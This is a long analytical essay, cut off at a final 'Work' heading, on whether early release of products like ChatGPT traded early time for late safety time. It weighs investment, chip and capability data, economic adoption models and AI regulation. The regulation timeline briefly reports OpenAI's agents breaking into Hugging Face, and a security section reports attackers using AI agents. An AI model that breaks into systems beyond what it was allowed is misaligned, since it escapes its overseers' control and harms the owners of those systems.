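In the comments on a forum copy of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions*, some readers tried to defend Altman. Their best argument was that the danger comes from idle chips rather than from chips in general. One reader compared this to a rocket, which releases its energy gradually at launch but would release it all at once if its tanks were filled with high explosive. On this view, if every new chip goes straight into use, developers get steady feedback and can find faults before the hardware is powerful enough to make them catastrophic. The same reader argued that companies now design chips for a particular kind of model, so a radically different and more dangerous AI might not run well on them.

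Another participant replied that if the danger is large numbers of chips plugged in everywhere, the obvious response is to make fewer. This largely holds even for specialized chips, because the factories that make them could also make more flexible ones.

The defense shows that buying chips is consistent with worrying about overhangs, if an overhang means idle chips. But under that definition, Altman's original reason for hurrying, that AGI would have fewer chips to expand into if it arrived soon, no longer applies. AGI could arrive in 2045 without a hardware overhang, provided that people found a use for every chip in the meantime.

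A better defense would be that developers are now spending almost as much as anyone can, so nobody could suddenly multiply their computing power when AGI arrives. Long construction times give this some support, but the defense works only if AGI arrives near the peak of the build-out and needs more chips to get much smarter. In a later comment, the article's author counted up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals for OpenAI in 2025 and thought the original criticism of Altman had held up. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Altman's purchases showed his excuse was hollow.

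### What the trade has to achieve

Simple arithmetic can state how good the bargain has to be. Suppose early release costs *a* months of time before AI becomes dangerous. With probability *p* it adds *b* months near the dangerous level, and otherwise it adds nothing. If one late month is worth *v* early ones, early release pays only when

*p* × *v* × *b* > *a*

A commenter on the case for short timelines guessed that methods and hardware contribute about equally to AI progress. If so, a six-month pause in AI research would stop work on methods while hardware kept improving, and three months' worth of progress would build up and arrive quickly once the pause ended. People would lose three of the six months they had gained.

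Early release is not exactly the reverse of a pause, but suppose the trade works in both directions, so that giving up six early months gains three late ones. For the trade to be worthwhile, each late month must be worth more than two early months if the late months are certain to come, and more than four if they have only an even chance of coming, because 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6.

The result depends on how much progress would accumulate during a pause. *My picture of the present in AI*, from 2026, gives a guess that better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If growth in computing power and spending on data account for the remaining 20% to 40%, a six-month pause in research would let 1.2 to 2.4 months of progress accumulate. This table gives the value a late month must exceed in each case.

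| Share of progress that piles up | Late months bought with six early ones | Needed if *p* = 1 | Needed if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Half | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 5 | 10 |

Another participant in the same discussion guessed that alignment researchers would find time during takeoff ten times as valuable as time before it. With that figure and a *p* of 0.5, hurrying is clearly worthwhile in the row for half but only breaks even in the last row, so the answer depends on which plausible estimates are used.

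Both *a* and *b* should be measured against what would have happened without the launch. Supporters often say that little time was lost by launching ChatGPT because a rival would soon have launched something similar. If so, *a* is small, perhaps a few weeks. But the rival's product would have used up much the same overhang a few weeks later, so *b* is small as well, and supporters can't fairly claim the full benefit of ending the overhang.

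### What is known about each quantity

The number of months lost to early products depends on how much investment those products caused, which is more a question about markets than about overhangs. Estimates of both *p* and *v* are close to guesswork. An extra month late in AI development helps only if companies and governments use it, and so far the leading companies have delayed work for weeks rather than years.

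Amodei and Christiano place a high value on extra time late in AI development, but the alignment researchers Scott Alexander consulted were less convinced. If Lifland is right that safety work needs many years of slower progress, three extra months at the end would help but would not be enough, however productive they were.

There is more evidence about *b*, but it is mixed. Much of it concerns how quickly methods improve. An older estimate was that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates about sixfold, and the most intuitive analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold. The older estimate covered only pretraining between 2012 and 2023, while MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, included later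 stages of training and looked at the most efficient models released since. If methods matter as much as the higher estimates suggest, less potential progress accumulates as idle hardware. But more would accumulate if researchers kept improving their methods while large training runs were paused.

Slower growth in computing might also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need chips for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model progress in methods as depending partly on investment in computing. If they are right, a slowdown in computing would leave less of an overhang for early release to prevent.

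A jump in 2026 partly tests whether years of commercial release keep progress smooth. Anthropic appeared to make at least half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers the explanation that Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic still had enough in reserve for a sudden jump after three years of releasing public products. Todd also thought that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index, and a single model is weak evidence of any trend.

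### When AI speeds up its own development

All of these calculations assume that progress in the late period has a fixed pace, but AI may speed it up. Suppose early release adds three months near the dangerous level at today's rate of progress. Those three months would shrink to six weeks if AI doubled the rate, and to nine days if AI made progress ten times faster.

Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineers do just part of the work and also have to wait for experiments. At that rate, three months of progress takes about two and a half months. But that estimate came before the summer, when Amodei saw progress speed up sharply, and AI systems have been improving quickly at the relevant tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems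 succeeded about 20% of the time on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 and had more or less mastered it fifteen months later.

Hardware built for customers could make the late period shorter still. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that as AI takes over more research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack sees this as a reason why the United States, with about nine times China's computing power for AI, has room to slow down. It also means that chips bought to answer customers' questions in 2026 could run AI researchers in 2028. If so, *b* may be negative, in which case early release would reduce the time available both early and late, and would not be worthwhile at any value of *v*.

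How much time early release gains later depends on whether AI can keep improving itself without new chips. Whitfill and his coauthors use a model that excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so in their model the supply of chips always limits the pace of progress. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to find large gains in efficiency on the hardware it already has. If they are right, using up idle chips in advance does little to slow the last stage of AI development.

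Faster AI research could also make late time more valuable. If AI sped up alignment research tenfold too, researchers could do three months' work in those nine days, so *v* would be larger even though *b* was smaller. But they would have to trust work from systems whose alignment was still uncertain, and people would have to check that work at human speed. Faster research also wouldn't give a parliament more than nine days to act.

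## How much early products raised investment and sped up AI

Whether early release is worthwhile depends partly on how much it speeds up AI. In January 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about ChatGPT's effect in the comments under Christiano's essay on RLHF. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both were guessing, but they gave enough of their reasoning for anyone to check it against later events.

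### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT should count as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano thought this was far too much. Many other things had shaped AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, the release of GPT-3, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If each were credited as generously, their effects would add up to many times the total variation to be explained.

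Habryka answered with a calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of this would go to new companies, and organizations like Google and Microsoft would spend the rest internally.
2. Investment varied by about 50% from year to year, depending on the markets and on how well products did.
3. Products explained about half of that variation, so $50–125 billion depended on them.
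4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of the part that depended on products. Habryka thought this reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years, and said that even 40% would not seem crazy.

Christiano had not realized that Habryka was counting AI investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion on top of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He also noticed a flaw in his own objection. The variances of independent causes add up, and each variance scales with the square of the cause's effect. A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each could together produce a typical swing of $100 billion in investment, because 100 × 10² = 100².

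They roughly agreed on how much the launch had raised investment, but disagreed on how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He estimated that the launch as a whole, including its other effects, would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks.

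Habryka thought ChatGPT would attract unusually harmful investment. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on trying to build it. He expected a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go towards building AGI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. This raises Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, so he raised his estimate to between eight and sixteen weeks.

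One reader thought $200–500 billion was much too high and guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries averaging $300,000, each could employ about 55,000 people on AI. Each company's entire workforce was only about 100,000 to 200,000. However, a lower total would make ChatGPT more important, since $10 billion is almost 7% of $150 billion.

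Christiano also guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought it might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days. He considered it debatable whether even that was bad.

### What made ChatGPT a success

Habryka gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT because he saw it as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. He added that Anthropic, which had many of the same people, was the only other company working on AI capabilities that had built its own RLHF system. If he was right, researchers who cared about safety removed an obstacle to selling language models sooner than competitors could have without them.

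Christiano thought the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT had less to do with RLHF than with other factors. The underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it very easy to try. The public had also not noticed how good language models had become. In comparisons of two GPT-3.5 models, one trained with RLHF and the other by imitating good answers, he had seen a real but modest difference. He thought training on good dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

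Other readers were divided. One thought the excitement came mainly from a free and convenient chat page. Another had tried to hold conversations with an earlier model and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. A third suggested that RLHF might be much more useful for preventing bad answers than for improving good ones, and that companies care most about bad answers when deciding whether to launch a product.

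Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its first users in February 2023, seemed to test whether a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Another forum member had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka accepted this and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Someone else in the discussion thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Bing also searched the web, so users could try to manipulate it by planting text for it to find.

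Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, so a stronger underlying model was not enough to make it behave well. The episode doesn't show how much RLHF mattered apart from careful training in general. It does suggest that a rival needed more than a strong model and a chat page to match ChatGPT, which makes it somewhat less likely that another company would have launched an equivalent product the next month.

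### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Google's managers responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" in December 2022. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. In April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google also introduced a fast track for safety and ethics reviews during this period.

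ChatGPT's launch clearly led Google to speed up its products. Its effect on Microsoft's investment is less clear, because news outlets had reported talks about a new investment in October 2022, the month before the launch.

Within about a week of Habryka's estimate, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, faster than any earlier consumer application. Habryka had not expected anything so extreme, and he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

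### What happened to investment

If ChatGPT quickly drew a lot of new money into AI, investment figures for 2023 should show a large increase. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for private investment, which covers venture capital and similar funding for AI companies, and for corporate investment, which also includes mergers, minority stakes and public offerings.

| Year | Private investment in AI | All corporate investment in AI |
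|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145 billion | $361 billion |
| 2022 | $113 billion | $253 billion |
| 2023 | $104 billion | $201 billion |
| 2024 | $151 billion | $253 billion |
| 2025 | $345 billion | $582 billion |

Both measures fell in the first full year after the launch. Investors were putting less money into technology in general as interest rates rose, so AI funding might have fallen further without ChatGPT. But private investment did not pass its 2021 level until 2024, and the large increase came in 2025, three years after the launch.

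Neither series includes what large companies spend on their own data centers. The blog Platformonomics has tracked this spending for ten years, and its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives growth rates for the four biggest spenders. The Amazon row covers only Amazon's cloud business.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | up 45% | up 83% | up 56% | $118 billion |
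| Google | roughly flat | up 63% | up 74% | $91.5 billion |
| Meta | down | up 40% | up 84% | $72.2 billion |
| Amazon (cloud) | down | about doubled | up 81% | $96.5 billion |

(The *AI Index Report* puts Google's 2025 figure at more than $150 billion, which looks like a mistake.)

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, increased its spending at once. Google took more than a year to start building data centers noticeably faster, despite its code red. Platformonomics points out that even companies experienced at building data centers worldwide need a long time to speed up. Total spending also doesn't always reflect a shift towards AI, such as the one Meta made in 2023 while cutting its budget.

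The $104 billion of private investment in 2023 is very close to the $100 billion Habryka expected for new companies. His guess of $100–400 billion inside the large companies looks too high, at least at the upper end. The growth rates imply that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business spent about $130 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, and much of that was for search, video and ordinary cloud computing. Salaries would add to the total, but $10 billion was probably closer to 5% of AI investment than to 2%.

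Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year since March 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that these companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to pay for further growth. If lenders lose confidence, a slump could follow some of the spending that early products brought forward, which would offset part of the speed-up in AI development.

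Products clearly attracted most of this money, though the first one may not have. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. Investors in 2025 could look at sales of coding assistants and business subscriptions, so they had much less need to rely on their impressions of a chatbot from 2022. There is therefore very strong evidence that successful AI products attract investment, but only weak evidence of how the timing of any one launch affected it.

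### Chips and training runs

Chip sales rose sooner than investment. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch links the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and notes that Nvidia's new H100 chip led it.

Chip sales ended 2023 at 2.4 times the level they would have reached if they had grown 2.5-fold again that year. That lead equals about eleven and a half months of growth at the slower rate. But ChatGPT accounts for only part of it. Nvidia had announced the H100 in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a much better chip would have sold well anyway. GPT-4 would also have impressed customers without ChatGPT.

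More chips do not always lead to more research on stronger models. Epoch AI found that the leading AI companies did not use most of the world's AI computing power. This partly supports Habryka's multiplier, since the average dollar spent on AI did little to build AGI, but it also means much of the money ChatGPT attracted may have gone elsewhere. The leading companies' share has been rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

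There was no comparable surge in the computing power used to train individual models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that this computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year for notable models since 2010. That growth had been under way for twelve years when ChatGPT was released, and it continued at about the same rate afterward.

Products may still have sped up AI by preventing a slowdown, even though the line on the graph stays straight. Each step of the trend costs more than the last, so continuing it takes a growing supply of money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A research laboratory with nothing to sell would have great difficulty raising that much.

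### Did AI itself start improving faster?

Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration on its capability index, starting in April 2024. A smaller one started that October on METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Epoch's data can't show much about what happened when ChatGPT launched, because the index starts in March 2022 and Epoch AI tested for acceleration against a trend that started in 2023. METR's series goes back to 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for time horizons, the length of tasks that models can handle, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and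 colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the doubling time was about 110 days (3.6 months) by November 2026. Public models could by then handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with hour-long tasks in March 2025.

The timing is compatible with ChatGPT having sped up AI progress. A product launched in late 2022 could easily take until 2024 to affect capabilities, because investors have to hear about it, companies have to order chips and build data centers, and researchers have to train models on the new hardware.

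But the details favor a technical explanation over money alone. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought an immediate jump in performance and progress two to three times as fast as before. The acceleration appeared on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes the answers usable for training. It did not appear on a fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools. More money alone would probably have helped more evenly. Greenblatt also noted that, by August 2025, several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump.

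The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If each company sped up once, at a different time, the most likely cause is that each learned to use the new training methods on a large scale. A lack of funds after ChatGPT doesn't easily explain Anthropic's delay, because the company had been raising money throughout.

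METR's evaluators thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the later acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily choose between their explanation and nostalgebraist's.

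If METR is right, products may have contributed indirectly. AI companies sell coding agents to customers and use the same kind of tool to build better models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Sales help pay for these tools, but a company could develop them just for its own use.

Leaders at Anthropic have attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better methods. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually estimated more. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point, according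 to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

This weakens any simple argument that ChatGPT brought in money that bought the chips that produced powerful AI. But money still matters. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and investment also pays for researchers.

### Why the fall in forecasts proves little

Forecasts of AGI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, moved much closer to the present around the time of the ChatGPT launch. Critics of the launch sometimes cite this shift as a measure of the damage. Scott Alexander's figures put AGI twenty years away before the forecasts changed and eight years away afterwards, which would make the damage twelve years.

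But forecasts can shorten because people have learned something new, even if AI progress has not sped up. ChatGPT showed millions of people what language models could already do, so many forecasters would have had good reason to shorten their timelines even if the launch had no effect on research. Even Habryka's upper estimate of sixteen weeks is only about a fortieth of twelve years.

Forecasters also read the same news and one another's predictions, so hundreds of them changing their minds together may amount to only a few independent judgements. At most, the fall shows how surprised people were. It gives some support to Christiano's view that the public had underestimated language models.

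### Redoing the estimates

Nobody can observe how much investment and AI progress there would have been if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The best substitute would be a country or industry that was the same in every way except for the launch, but none exists. ChatGPT reached the whole industry at once, while technology investment was falling and a new generation of chips was arriving. Reasoning models then changed the rate of progress before the effects of the first two years of investment were clear.

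Competitors make the comparison even harder. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Claude the same day. If GPT-4 alone would have set off the same rush of investment, ChatGPT brought that rush forward by at most about fifteen weeks, which is close to Habryka's upper estimate. That limit is not firm, because Anthropic waited to launch Claude until the gap with public models had narrowed and might have waited longer without ChatGPT. GPT-4 might also have attracted less attention if OpenAI had offered it only to programmers.

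Christiano suggested it was better to ask how many dollars of investment the launch had moved forward, and by how long. The answer depends heavily on whether ChatGPT gave the industry a one-time boost or made it permanently faster. A model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which AI's time horizons grow in proportion to the growth rate of computing power, can be used to recalculate the 2023 figures under both assumptions.

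- Single push: ChatGPT raised the level of computing power devoted to AI by a fraction *x*. Computing power then went on growing 4.5-fold a year, as before. Powerful AI arrives earlier by ln(1 + *x*) ÷ ln(4.5) years, the time computing power would have needed to grow by that fraction.
- Lasting change: ChatGPT made progress faster by a fraction *x* all the way to powerful AI, which would otherwise have arrived ten years after the launch. It now arrives earlier by 10*x* ÷ (1 + *x*) years.

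| Increase | Where it comes from | Single push | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion out of $500 billion | 0.7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 5% | $10 billion out of $200 billion | 1.7 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 6% | 2% with Habryka's multiplier of 3 | 2 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 25% | 5% with Habryka's multiplier of 5 | 8 weeks | 104 weeks |

With an increase of 2–5%, a single push speeds up AI by roughly the one or two weeks that Christiano guessed, although he did not show how he reached his figure. Even with Habryka's largest multiplier, the estimate only just reaches eight weeks, the bottom of his range of eight to sixteen. A larger estimate requires assuming that the launch changed how fast the companies were racing, as Habryka suspected it might have. The same $10 billion can therefore speed up AI by less than a week or by about two years, depending on assumptions that neither Christiano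 nor Habryka could test.

The figures in both columns would fall by roughly half if methods improved at the same pace regardless of investment. This follows from Epoch AI's estimate that software makes training about six times more efficient each year, which implies that better methods contribute slightly more than computing power.

Chip sales offer another way to compare the two estimates. If ChatGPT caused all the extra growth in chip sales in 2023, and AI progress followed chip sales exactly, it would have brought powerful AI forward by about fifty weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would then mean ChatGPT caused 2–8% of that growth, and Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks would mean it caused 16–32%. Even with so many other causes, 2–8% seems somewhat too low for the product that started the rush, while 16–32% does not seem absurd.

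The evidence after 2022 fits a one-time speedup better than a lasting change in the pace of AI progress, at least for this launch. The surge in chip sales lasted about a year, and the size of training runs stayed on its earlier trend. The launch therefore more plausibly sped up AI by several weeks, perhaps a few months, than by years.

The assumption of a lasting change fits the sale of AI products as a whole better. Without any customers, AI companies probably could not have kept increasing their computing power at the old rate, and the resulting delay to powerful AI would have grown every year. Critics of the entire commercial race can therefore point to a much larger speedup than critics of ChatGPT alone. But OpenAI could not have prevented that larger speedup by holding back one chatbot, because its competitors would also have had to stay out of the market.

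## Whether society has adapted in the time early release gave it

Early release is supposed to help people outside AI companies. Lawmakers, employers, election officials and network administrators encounter each model while it is still fairly weak, which gives them time to prepare for the next one. As Altman put it, "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". ChatGPT is now four years old, so there is a record to check this claim against.

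*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as changes in the rest of society that reduce the harm AI does, excluding changes to the AI itself or to who can get it. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing fake emails, a company can make its employees' addresses harder to find, train employees to spot the emails, or limit what a thief could do with stolen data. The paper describes a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and measure whether it works.

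The case for early release also needs a deadline for adaptation. On a stricter definition, people have adapted to a model when they have noticed a harm, made a defense or a rule against it, and got it working before a newer model changes the problem. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Cigarettes changed little in that time, whereas newer AI models can change the problem. This definition would also supply the condition missing from Scott Alexander's rule that developers should wait for society to adapt before releasing again.

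### Two economic models

Economists have studied whether to adopt a powerful technology early or late when nobody yet knows how harmful it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many industries, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether one will happen, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely. If it happens, some industries cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology has become.

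In this model, an industry should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, times the rate at which it arrives if it is, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the value of everything it would then lose. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical illustration, the first three start at 20%, 5% a year and 50%, which multiply to half a percent a year. But because the damage continues forever, the most dangerous industries would lose the equivalent of about 336 years of their current output. Each year of use therefore brings an expected loss of about 1.7 years' output, so these industries should wait a long time.

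On the best path, the safest industries switch first, and the rest follow faster as confidence grows. The whole economy takes about 40 years to switch. If the new technology improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because the possible damage also grows faster and a short delay only slightly reduces the large long-run benefit. Companies left to themselves switch too soon because they bear only part of the damage.

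This looks bad for early release, but it depends on an assumption Acemoglu and Lensman made for simplicity. People in their model learn by waiting, and they learn equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman thought this was reasonable because people can recognize many misuses before a technology spreads. They conceded that early use might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few industries.

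Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods, and wider use of AI in the first makes people more likely to discover before the second whether it is harmful. His main result is that society has a reason to adopt AI faster if people can discover a harm only by using AI and can stop once they find it.

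A small example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose an AI system brings benefits worth 10 in each period, with a 40% chance that it also does harm worth 30 in each period. On average, a period of use loses 2, because 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2, so a regulator might want to forbid it. But if only use can reveal the harm, one period of use also shows whether the system is harmful. If it proves harmless, which has a 60% chance, people use it for a second period and gain another 10. Otherwise they stop using it. The expected total is −2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4, compared with 0 under a ban.

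If a laboratory test would reveal the harm equally well, society can skip the first period's loss and expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. But if only use reveals the harm and people can't stop once they have started, the second period also loses 2 on average, and the total is −4.

| What can reveal the harm | Can people stop? | Use it at once | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only use | Yes | +4 | 0 | Use it at once |
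| A perfect test | Yes | +4 | +6 | Wait |
| Only use | No | −4 | 0 | Wait |
| A perfect test | No | −4 | +6 | Wait |

Real cases fall between these extremes. Under the same formulas, waiting is worth 8*c* − 2 if a test catches a real harm with probability *c*. If people can stop, waiting beats immediate use only when the test catches more than 75% of real harms. If there is no test, and people have a chance *s* of getting stuck, immediate use is worth 4 − 8*s*. That is above zero only if *s* is below 50%, the same figure as in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration.

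The choice between early and limited release can therefore depend on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for direct effects but less well when the harm depends on how people behave. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behavior once millions of people use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

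Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman consider a series of increasingly strong models, so nobody in their economies can learn about a strong system from a weak one, which is the main benefit supporters of early release hope for. Supporters also tend to assume that they can undo a release. A company can withdraw a model it sells through its own website, but the habits people have formed around the model are harder to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

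### Law

European legislators have made the most thorough attempt to regulate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate these models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers took effect three years and eight months after ChatGPT launched.

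| Date | Step by governments | What developers were doing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States announce safety institutes | ChatGPT is eleven months old and GPT-4 almost eight |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | OpenAI releases its first reasoning model six weeks later |
| August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 five days later |
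| June 2026 | A US executive order calls for voluntary early access to top models | Anthropic has already kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public for two months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month before |
| December 2026 | Six companies must have safety teams and outside auditors under an agreement with the White House | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

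The European rules still have some use despite the missed deadline. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Legislators agreed on these rules when chatbots were the main product, but the wording is broad enough to cover the agents of 2026.

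It is too early to know whether the rules work, and the resources for enforcing them look limited. The EU's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that only eight member states had named their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. It also reported that Brando Benifei, who had guided the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

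The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act regulates too much, but complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only given itself more time.

The US government was quicker once it decided to act. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information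 on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A government that can act within days can keep up with new models, but because the procedure is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it detects any problems.

The safety institutes have made steadier progress. When Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024, Britain's institute had not obtained access to frontier models before their release. By 2026 it had its own simulated hacking exercise and was publishing reports on what frontier models could do.

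### Security

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the center did not consider them novel. It said good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

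So defenders need measures that security specialists were recommending long before ChatGPT, such as installing updates promptly and restricting access to important systems. People noticed the danger, but many organizations did not use these defenses. Another year of warning would help such an organization only if it acted on it.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at particular risk because they lack the staff to defend themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they find some reassurance in the automated tools that have for years found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own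 systems. Still, for a time in the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the change to AI to be smooth by default.

### Work

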